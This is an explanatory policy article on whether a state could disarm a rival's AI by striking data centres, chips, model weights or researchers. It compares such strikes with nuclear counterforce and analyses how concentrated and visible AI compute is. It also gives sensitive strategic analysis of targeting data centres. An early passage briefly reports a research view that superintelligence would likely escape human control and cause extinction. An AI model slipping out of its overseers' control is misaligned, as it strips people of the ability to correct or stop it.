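# Could a state disarm a rival's AI, and would trying make war or an arms race more likely?

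## What would it mean to disarm a rival's AI?

A disarming strike on a rival's AI would be an attack that leaves the rival without usable AI. The attacker might target the specialised chips that run AI systems, the factories that make those chips, the files that hold the finished systems, or the people who know how to build more. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where planners have long asked whether one side could destroy the other's weapons before the other could fire them. For AI, a defence planner would ask whether the country's forces could take away enough of the rival's AI for long enough to matter, and whether the country could bear the rival's retaliation.

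*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats strikes on the data centres behind military AI as plausible, and draws a parallel with the lists of airfields and missile silos that planners kept during the Cold War. Data centres have been attacked this year in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, as Mint's *Decoded* recounts, though on far too small a scale to disarm anyone.

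### Why a state might consider it

The scenario involves two rival states, one leading in AI and the other behind, and most writers have the United States and China in mind. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the logic applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason to attack than China does.

The laggard's main fear is that the leader will build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist it militarily. Delaney sets out the usual reasoning. Once AI systems can do AI research, each better system speeds up work on the next, so a small lead may widen quickly. The leader can then turn its software advantage into economic and industrial strength, and eventually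 into weapons. On this account, the danger depends on the size of the gap, so a laggard that stays nearly level has little to fear from reaching superintelligence a week late.

A state might also fear that its rival will build superintelligence and lose control of it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence, and human extinction as the likely result. A government that accepted their view could want to stop a rival's project even if it had no wish to win the race. But it would gain little by doing so if it then took the same risk with its own project.

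The state that leads in AI can also have a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war, a war that a state starts because it expects its position to worsen if it waits. They judged such a war unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A state that had just reached AGI might therefore attack a rival that was about to catch up.

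Scholars disagree about how much weight these motives deserve. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that neither new weapons nor faster growth would let a state conquer a rival with a well-protected nuclear arsenal. If he is right, the laggard has much less reason to strike. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. But he also notes that deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it really is. A laggard that expects ruin therefore has reason to attack even if it is mistaken.

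### What an AI capability consists of

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of learned numbers. Training produces these weights. Engineers start with roughly random weights, feed the model huge quantities of data, measure the error in its output, and have computers adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this across all the data can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. When someone asks it a question, chips compute an answer from the weights without changing them.

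Both activities require compute, which CNAS (2025) describes as specialised chips in massive data centres that provide the computing power to train, enhance and deploy models. A data centre is a building or campus that holds the chips in racks and supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. According to the Modern War Institute, a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Large AI data centres therefore need heavy electrical and cooling equipment and cannot be moved at short notice.

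After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable drive. Using the model requires both the file and chips to run it, so in principle an attacker could end that capability by removing every copy of the file or all the chips. If only the file were removed, the owner could still use the chips to run another model, or to train a new one given the data, skill and time.

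### What could be attacked

The targets Mueller lists in Kreps and colleagues are laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, models, and people from researchers to investors. Grouping these into installed compute, future compute, weights and know-how helps in judging how long the damage would last.

Installed compute means the chips already in place, with the power and cooling that keep them running. An attacker can disable it without destroying the chips. Mint points out that damage to electrical or cooling equipment can stop a facility whose servers are intact, and a state that repairs the equipment can use its chips again. Not all of a state's compute is on its own soil. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats where to build such facilities as a strategic decision about which assets and workloads belong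 in which jurisdictions. A rival's data centre abroad may be easier to reach, but hitting it also means attacking the host country.

Future compute is whatever the chip supply chain would have delivered later. An attacker can reduce it without force, because a state that cannot make its own chips depends on foreign suppliers who can cut it off, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes. The distinction between installed and future compute matters because the stock of chips is growing. If a rival has 100 units of compute and is on course to double that within a year, a strike that destroys 90 units but leaves the supply chain alone would leave it with 110 units a year later. That is more than it had on the day of the attack, though only 55 per cent of the 200 it would otherwise have had. If the strike had also stopped deliveries,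 the rival would still have 10.

Weights pose almost the reverse problem. They may have taken months to produce on thousands of chips, but their owner can copy them in a fraction of that time, and destroying one copy does not remove the capability if another survives. Stealing the weights does not help either, because the owner keeps the original. To remove the capability by attacking the weights, the attacker would have to find and erase every usable copy, or corrupt them in a way that the owner could not undo.

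Know-how means the researchers and the algorithms they use to turn compute and data into a capable model. Much of it is in people's heads or in published papers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on large clusters in particular places. It concludes that action against big data centres could slow AI development but would be unlikely to halt it for good. As algorithms improve, the rival needs fewer chips to reach the same level, so the amount of compute it has to replace after a strike falls each year.

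These dependencies determine how a rival can rebuild its capability after an attack, a process called reconstitution. Factories can replace chips, and researchers with enough chips can train new weights. An attack on installed compute alone leaves the rival with nearly everything it needs to recover, so the effect lasts only until the compute is replaced.

### What an attack could achieve

Temporary disruption, in which a service stops and then returns with little lost, is at the mild end. Mint reports that after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf, most customers resumed operations in other regions from backups or copies. However, Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites. The same strike can therefore briefly interrupt one user's service and permanently destroy another's data, depending on whether a second copy existed elsewhere.

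Delay means the rival reaches a given level of AI later than it otherwise would. For a state that wants to overtake its rival, the value of a delay depends on the gap between them. A strike that sets the leader back by a year, with no damage to the laggard, would put the laggard ahead if the gap was six months. If the gap was three years, the strike would anger the leader and still leave it ahead. A state that wants time to negotiate, or to work on keeping AI under control, will instead judge whether the delay is long enough for that work.

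Under lasting denial, the rival stays below some level of AI capability for years, because it cannot rebuild or because the attacker keeps destroying what it rebuilds. The rival may still keep the AI it already has. For instance, it might be unable to train frontier models but go on running older ones in its intelligence services and drones.

Disarmament, the most demanding result, would leave the rival with no usable AI capability and no way to restore it soon. What counts as usable depends on the purpose. A handful of surviving chips would be useless for training a new frontier model but might be enough to run an existing one for a few military users. An attacker that fears a future superintelligence could accept less than disarmament, such as a delay, but delay would not satisfy an attacker that fears AI its rival is already using, for example in cyberattacks.

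### Counterforce and the two tests

Nuclear strategists distinguish counterforce from countervalue attacks. A counterforce attack targets a rival's means of exerting power, which are its weapons in nuclear strategy and its compute and model weights in the case of AI. A countervalue attack targets what a society values, such as its cities or its economy. The two are hard to separate with AI, because the same data centre may serve an army and a bank. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, included AI data centres among the American "economic targets" he threatened. A Persian-language article by Young Journalists Club said the threat to American AI centres mattered because damage would set the United States back in its AI competition with China and bring down the American stock market. A single strike would then have both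 a counterforce effect, the setback in AI, and a countervalue effect, the fall in the market.

A second-strike capability consists of forces that would survive an attack and could inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the standard account of mutual assured destruction, in which the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters both sides from a large-scale nuclear attack if each side's nuclear weapons can survive the other's first blow. pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* accordingly counts a strike as successful only if the attacker incapacitates the enemy arsenals and does not receive unacceptable damage in return.

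Any proposed strike on a rival's AI should be judged both on how much capability it would remove, and for how long, and on whether the attacker could bear the response. In a nuclear strike these are nearly the same question, because the weapons that the attacker destroys are the ones that would have hit back. They are separate questions in a strike on AI, because a nuclear-armed state could lose every data centre it owns and still have its missiles.

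Retaliation is unacceptable when the harm the attacker expects from it exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain or avoid by striking. In the simplest form, this means *p* × *H* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability the attacker gives to retaliation, *H* is the harm it would suffer, and *G* is the value it places on the result of the strike. If *H* is a nuclear attack on the attacker's cities, even a small *p* may make retaliation unacceptable. *G* grows with the attacker's fear, so a government convinced that its survival was at stake might accept risks that would look absurd to anybody else. *G* also depends on the first test, because a strike that gains six months is worth less than one that gains ten years, though the rival may be just as angry about either.

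### Deterrence and stability

A state that wants to prevent such an attack can work on either test. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the strike would fail. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, includes active defences, concealment, hardening, redundancy and the capacity to rebuild. The defender pays for most of these measures in advance, and they may slow its own AI work. Mueller adds that poor odds will not deter an attacker that has almost nothing to lose by trying. This matters particularly for cyberattacks.

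Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, though the attack remains possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure. Rivals may doubt such threats because carrying them out usually hurts the state that made them too. A state can also threaten sabotage. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter any bid for AI dominance by standing ready to disable it.

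Even an unused capability could change how the two states behave. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. Fearon, writing about nuclear forces in Kreps and colleagues, thinks a premeditated first strike is improbable and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Vulnerable data centres could create the same pressure to strike first if both states expected their AI to matter in the fighting. The leading state might then attack only because it expected to lose its own compute within hours.

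Arms-race stability means that, outside a crisis, neither side feels pressed to build up because of what the other is building. RAND, the American research institute, compares the race to AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China might each push ahead for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. The ability to destroy a rival's AI would add another thing to compete over. The leader might build the means to strike, and the laggard might respond by hiding and duplicating its data centres. Those precautions could make a crisis safer, since a first strike would achieve less. But they could also leave the leader unable to tell how much compute the laggard had, and inclined to build more of its own in case the laggard had a lot.

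## How does the problem differ from destroying nuclear forces?

Strategists have studied disarming strikes on nuclear forces since the 1950s. Some of their reasoning also applies to data centres, but the rest depends on facts about nuclear weapons that do not hold for chips or model weights.

### How strategists assess a nuclear first strike

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence depends on the weapons a country could still use after an enemy strike. Many Western commentators in the late 1950s thought that even a few hydrogen bombs made a country safe from attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles even if its opponent had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate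 sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, and its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force seems least able to clear. For instance, Leitenberg (1985) noted in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that an attack on command centres alone could be far smaller than one on the missiles and still leave a state unable to use its forces as it had planned.

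In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argue that technology is undermining the ways states hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes these as hardening, concealment and redundancy. States harden missiles by putting them in bunkers or silos (reinforced underground launch tubes), conceal them by moving and hiding them, and create redundancy by keeping large and varied forces. Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy defeats hardening, better sensors weaken concealment, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have reduced redundancy.

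### The probability of destroying a silo

The standard calculation starts with one warhead and one silo. In the simplest model that Washburn (2002) sets out in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a weapon destroys any target within a fixed distance, its lethal radius, and leaves anything farther away unharmed. Shots scatter around the target in a bell-curve pattern, and the median miss distance is the radius of the circle that contains half of them. The probability that one shot destroys the target is then:

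*P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

If the two distances are equal, *P* is 0.5, since half the shots land within the lethal radius. If the lethal radius is twice the median miss distance, the exponent is 4 and the chance of a miss is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so *P* is 0.9375. If a second shot is independent of the first, the chance that both miss is 0.0625², or 0.0039, so two shots destroy the silo with probability 0.9961.

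Two shots would have a 0.9961 probability of destroying a given silo, but the attacker has to destroy every silo. Lieber and Press take 200 silos as an example of a large arsenal. Two shots at each would leave 200 × 0.0039 = 0.78 expected survivors, and the chance that none survives is 0.9961²⁰⁰, or about 46 per cent. After using 400 warheads, the attacker would still have about a 54 per cent chance of facing at least one surviving missile.

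| Lethal radius / median miss distance | One shot destroys the silo | Two shots destroy it | Expected survivors of 200 | Chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50 | practically zero |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.956 | 8.8 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 0.9961 | 0.78 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.999996 | 0.0008 | 99.9% |

Accuracy matters so much because the formula squares the ratio. According to the Belfer Center brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. In the formula, that increase corresponds to a roughly fivefold rise in the ratio, from 0.37 to 1.82.

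Hardening has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the lethal radius. Leitenberg compares a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 300 pounds per square inch with one that can withstand 2,000. By an approximation in Washburn's notes, a one-megaton warhead with a median miss of a quarter of a nautical mile would have an 81 per cent chance of destroying the weaker silo and a 33 per cent chance of destroying the stronger one. Redundancy also helps the defender. pimpale cites a secret American study of 1983 on whether a new missile could destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Even with a 0.9961 probability of destroying each silo, between five and six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be under half of one per cent.

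### What the formula leaves out

The figure of 0.9961 assumes that the two shots are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Washburn points out that a misaligned aiming system, or a mistake about the target's location, shifts every shot in the same direction, so the shots land close together in the wrong place. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has the wrong position for any given silo, about ten of the 200 silos will survive however many warheads the attacker adds, because every shot at a wrong position will miss. The 46 per cent figure also assumes that whether one silo survives is independent of whether the others do. A guidance fault shared by the whole missile fleet could leave most of the silos standing, which would be practically impossible if the outcomes were independent.

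The formula also leaves out missiles that never arrive. If one in ten fails in flight, the probability that two shots destroy a target falls from 0.9961 to 0.976. Expected survivors rise to about five, and the chance that none survive drops below 1 per cent. The attacker could add a third warhead, but planners used to worry about fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. According to Ludvik's summary in *Article Review 88* (2017), Lieber and Press answer that modern warheads that arrive will not miss, so the attacker needs extra ones only to make up for those that fail on the way.

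Leitenberg was more sceptical of such estimates. He thought that most published figures for a Soviet strike on American silos greatly exaggerated the losses because they ignored major uncertainties, and that the success of an American strike was just as unclear. The calculations usually assume that the missiles stay in their silos during the attack, but the defender might launch them on warning, and the incoming warheads would then hit empty silos.

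Missiles on submarines and trucks pose a harder problem, because the attacker first has to find them. If it can find each of 20 mobile launchers with probability 0.8, four will survive on average, even if its warheads never miss. Lieber and Press's critics have concentrated on this point. In an exchange of letters in 2018, Saperstein objected that their article did not establish a significant threat to missile submarines. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT, in the same exchange, complained that it listed advances in sensors without comparing them with advances in hiding. Lieber and Press replied that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, but this record covers only Soviet submarines. In the 2019 correspondence *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues argued that any assessment of American submarines must start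 from the maximum range at which an enemy could hear one, and that Lieber and Press had not estimated it.

There is more evidence on mobile launchers. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) concluded that China could not be sure its launchers would survive a nuclear attack, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, modelled the contest in more detail and found that tracking would take 50 or more radar satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that the defender could defeat them with cheap countermeasures, some of which it already had. Lieber and Press's own detailed analysis covered North Korea, and Ludvik notes that they admit its results do not carry over directly to countries as big as Russia and China. The public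 evidence favours the critics on large countries, at least once the launchers have left their bases.

pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because most launchers are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But an attack without a preceding crisis may also be the least likely kind. Von Hippel's *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017) begins with a remark by William Perry, a former American defence secretary, that a bolt from the blue "was never the threat" and that the danger was always blundering into nuclear war.

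### Survivors and retaliation

An attack that would fail against nuclear silos might succeed against data centres. If the attacker fires only one shot at each of the 200 silos, with the same 0.9375 chance of destroying it, 12.5 silos survive on average, and the attacker might lose a dozen cities. If the targets are instead 200 data centres of equal size, the same attack leaves the rival with an average of 6.25 per cent of its compute. That is probably too little to keep up in training frontier models, and the surviving chips cannot destroy a city.

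An attack on nuclear forces can fail if even a few weapons survive. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small probability of retaliation is enough. By contrast, an attack meant to slow a rival's AI training can succeed even if some data centres survive. If the aim is to stop the rival from using its existing models, however, a few surviving sites might be enough for the attack to fail. Data centres also vary in size, so the percentage of sites destroyed could be a poor guide to the percentage of compute destroyed.

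A state that attacks a rival's AI remains exposed to retaliation. A successful strike on a rival's nuclear forces lowers *H*, the harm from retaliation, but a strike on data centres leaves *H* unchanged. Success may even raise *p*, the probability of retaliation, because a state that has lost its whole AI industry has more to avenge than one that has lost a tenth of it.

The victim would therefore have the means to retaliate, but it might choose not to. Nuclear strategists argued over the same question during the Cold War. According to Leitenberg, the American official and strategist Paul Nitze thought a Soviet strike on American land-based missiles could leave the United States afraid to respond, because the Soviet Union would hold enough weapons in reserve to destroy American cities. Critics such as McGeorge Bundy and Richard Garwin answered that nobody could assume American leaders would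 hold back, and that Soviet leaders would expect them to retaliate. A state that attacked a rival's AI would also have to bet that the rival would not retaliate, even though the rival's nuclear forces would be intact. It might be a better bet than the one Nitze described, because the victim would have suffered no nuclear explosions and far fewer deaths.

Some AI may be part of a state's means of retaliation. The head of the American nuclear forces told the Senate in 2025 that they would use AI to improve situational awareness and speed up human decisions, according to the Modern War Institute. If an attacker hit a data centre that supported such systems, the victim could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. This would make a strike on AI more like nuclear counterforce, and more dangerous to the attacker.

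### Time, mobility and replacement

A nuclear first strike has to hit almost everything at once, because a missile that survives the first few minutes can be launched before the attacker aims again. An attacker of data centres has time to fire once at every site, see which ones still work, and fire again only at those. With the figures used above, this takes 200 shots in the first round and an average of 12.5 in the second, and leaves the same 0.78 expected survivors as 400 shots fired in a single round. But this saving depends on the attacker being able to tell a disabled site from a working one, and on the victim not hitting back between the rounds.

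Data centres are also far easier to hit than missiles in a well-protected force. They lack a silo's reinforced concrete and, unlike mobile missiles, cannot move into hiding when a crisis begins. The owner could spread the risk by building more, smaller sites. Wohlstetter considered this for bomber bases and found it worthwhile only up to a point, because the defender had to buy a whole base for each extra weapon the enemy had to deliver. The trade-off is also unfavourable for the owner of a large data centre, which can cost billions of dollars.

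A rival's ability to replace what was destroyed matters much less in nuclear planning than in planning a strike on AI. A destroyed missile only has to stay out of action until the war ends, which may be within hours. An attacker that fears a rival's AI needs the damage to last as long as it feels threatened. Because the rival can keep buying chips, even a perfect strike could prove insufficient a few years later unless the attacker was willing to strike again. Each further strike would give the rival another occasion to retaliate.

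### Copies, owners and visibility

A company can copy model weights far more easily than a state can build another warhead, because each warhead needs its own fissile material, which is expensive to produce. Finding the last copy of the weights is like finding the last submarine, but it may be harder, because the owner could make ten more copies in an afternoon and a navy cannot build submarines that quickly. A slow attack on data centres gives the owner more time to make copies, which offsets some of the advantage of firing in rounds.

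States own nuclear weapons and keep them apart from civilian life, whereas private companies own most advanced AI and run it in data centres that civilians also use. These companies answer to shareholders and customers, so they choose sites for cheap power and good network connections rather than for protection against missiles.

The Modern War Institute also notes that AI development is partly open-source, whereas governments in the early nuclear age isolated their scientists. A rival that had lost all of its own weights could download an open model that someone else had trained. A state that had lost its nuclear forces could not replace them in a similar way, because no other state makes its warheads freely available.

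The attacker would also find it harder to know when to strike. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute doubts that the first superintelligence will leave a comparable trace. Satellites may show a large data centre, but not how capable its models are. The institute cites the surprise over the efficient models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that outsiders can badly misjudge a rival's progress. A state that planned to strike just before its rival reached superintelligence could easily act years too early, or too late.

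Wohlstetter warned defenders not to take comfort in uncertainty, because a nuclear attacker can study the defences for years and choose the best moment to strike. An attacker of AI has the same advantage against buildings, but the defender knows better than the attacker how many copies of the weights exist and how capable the model is.

### Are unfinished nuclear programmes a closer analogy?

A strike on AI is arguably more like an attack on a nuclear weapons programme than an attack on an arsenal. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor and the later strikes on Iran's nuclear sites hit facilities that might one day have contributed to a bomb. The attackers used conventional weapons against a small number of buildings, and they could gain from a delay even if they did not destroy everything. The victims kept their scientists and could try to rebuild. A strike on data centres would share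 all of these features, but a strike on 200 silos would share very few. Nuclear programmes have also faced covert sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A state can't build a nuclear bomb until it has produced enough fissile material, so an attacker can try to strike before then. AI has no comparable period, because each generation of models is useful while engineers train the next. AI is also much more embedded in the civilian economy than uranium enrichment is.

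The most serious weakness is that Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when they were attacked, whereas the United States and China both do. Ludvik found that great powers had sometimes considered disarming weaker states with small nuclear arsenals, but that none of these crises ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. The stronger side had some hope of destroying those arsenals, but an attack on Chinese or American AI would leave a much larger arsenal intact.

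Attacks on nuclear programmes are a better guide than nuclear forces to what a strike on AI could achieve, because they show how delay and rebuilding work. But they are a poor basis for judging how much harm the attacker would suffer, because the states attacked could not respond with nuclear weapons and the AI rival could.

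## How concentrated is AI compute, and could an attacker find it?

To attack a rival's data centres, a state has to know how many matter and where they are. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware through satellite images, building permits, customs records and company statements.

### The American and Chinese shares

About 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. An older survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent, but it counted the performance of known supercomputers, while the newer estimate relies on customs records. The lower figure for China therefore does not necessarily mean that its share has fallen.

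Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone has roughly a quarter, about two and a half times China's share, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

The Chinese numbers are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound, and left China out of its chart of planned expansion because it had too little information. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) added up publicly disclosed plans for 2030 and found 35.3 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States, 2.5 in China and 1.4 in the United Kingdom, out of 48.5 worldwide. That would give China only 5 per cent, which probably reflects what China discloses more than what it will build.

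### The largest sites

The table lists the five sites with the most compute in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, all American, and adds a large Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for comparison. Epoch measures a site's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. It measures a site's size by IT power, the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

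| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger (China) | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

Horinger has 5 to 6 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than New Carlisle, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

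Epoch AI's dataset has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, and the five largest account for 28 per cent of that power. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the dataset covered 46 per cent of the world's compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

These figures suggest that an attacker that destroyed the 36 largest known sites would remove between about a quarter and just under half of the world's AI compute. The 94 sites outside the top five average 120 megawatts each. The 31 largest of those must average at least that much, so the top 36 sites account for at least 52 per cent of the power in the dataset. If compute is roughly proportional to power, this is about 24 per cent of the world's AI compute. The share cannot exceed the 46 per cent held by all 99 sites, unless Epoch has missed some very large sites or its coverage estimate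 is too low.

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute may also be becoming more concentrated. When Epoch launched an earlier version of the database, the 13 large American sites in it had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or some 15 per cent of the world total, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The five sites at the top of the table now have 4.9 million.

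### How to read a concentration curve

To draw a concentration curve for a country, an analyst ranks its sites from largest to smallest and adds up their capacity in that order. The useful figures are how many sites it takes to pass 50, 80 and 90 per cent of the total. Suppose a country has 1,000 units of compute at 100 sites. Five sites have 60 units each, fifteen have 20, thirty have 8 and fifty have 3.2.

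| Sites counted, largest first | Share of the country's compute |
|---|---|
| 5 | 30% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 45 | 80% |
| 69 | 90% |
| 100 | 100% |

The attacker has to destroy 15 sites to remove the first 50 per cent of the rival's compute, 30 more to reach 80 per cent, and another 24 to reach 90 per cent. The last tenth is spread over 31 sites. To disarm the rival, the attacker has to destroy nearly all the sites, even though each of the last strikes removes very little.

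A curve includes only the sites the analyst has found. If this country had another 500 units of compute at sites the attacker didn't know about, the 15 largest known sites would hold 33 per cent of its compute instead of 50, and destroying all 100 known sites would remove only 67 per cent.

The United States may be in a similar position. If every site in Epoch's dataset were American, the 46 per cent of world compute it covers would be about 64 per cent of the American total. The real figure is lower because some of the sites are abroad. On Epoch's central estimate, an attacker using only this list could destroy every site on it and still not reach the 80 per cent point. Much of the remaining compute is probably in smaller or older facilities, because Epoch prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. For China, the public data are too sparse to draw even the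 first half of the curve.

The curve also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, if they share an operator or hardware owner. One site can therefore be a campus with many buildings, which may take more than one strike to disable. The number of sites on the curve is the minimum number of places an attacker would have to hit.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

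Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site with a gigawatt of IT power has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, even if its chips are underground. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Construction gives further warning. Free, low-resolution satellite images can show land clearing, and in the United States local permits often list how many generators a site will have. Epoch AI used commercial images to follow the Horinger campus in China from land clearing in October 2023 to its first working building in June 2025. It used traces of spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and, in one case, cars parked outside to judge which buildings were running. It also concluded that one of the three zones lacked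 the cooling that AI needs. An intelligence service could presumably do better.

Epoch uses a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers can draw. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power each chip and its supporting hardware need. Analysis suggests that the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but errors can be larger. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook one type of cooler for another. Such errors matter little to an attacker that only has to find the building, but they could put a site in the wrong place on the concentration curve.

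A state could still hide some compute. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, although Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A state could also divide its chips among small sites. Splitting Horinger's 170 megawatts into 17 sites of 10 megawatts would make each one look much more like an ordinary data centre. A faithful decoy would be expensive. Epoch's cost model puts the building, land and utilities at about $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips.

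China's own chips make data centers harder to hide. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. A site like Horinger therefore uses about two and a half times as much power, and gives off that much more heat, for the same compute.

### What an attacker might not know

Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon and Oracle. The rental terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but a developer's total does not show where it is training its next model. A developer can also save a half-trained model and continue the run elsewhere.

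This uncertainty matters most to an attacker that wants to keep the strike small. If a training run is equally likely to be at any of five sites, a strike on one has a 20 per cent chance of hitting it. The attacker could strike all five to be sure of hitting it, but the rival would then have much more to retaliate for.

Some chips do not appear in official records. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and eight times what Horinger has now. Trade statistics offer some support. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggled chips need power and cooling like any others, so a large cluster would still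 be visible from above. Outsiders would miss scattered groups of a few thousand chips, or fail to notice that a building holds far better chips than they assume.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme requiring suppliers to check who their customers are. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more while concealing its strengths and weaknesses. These aims conflict because a cluster that large is hard to hide, though China could probably more easily hide what the cluster was doing.

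At least from public sources, China would know more about where American compute is than the United States would know about where Chinese compute is, so an American attacker would be less sure it had found every chip. But a Chinese attacker would have to destroy far more compute.

### Compute in other countries

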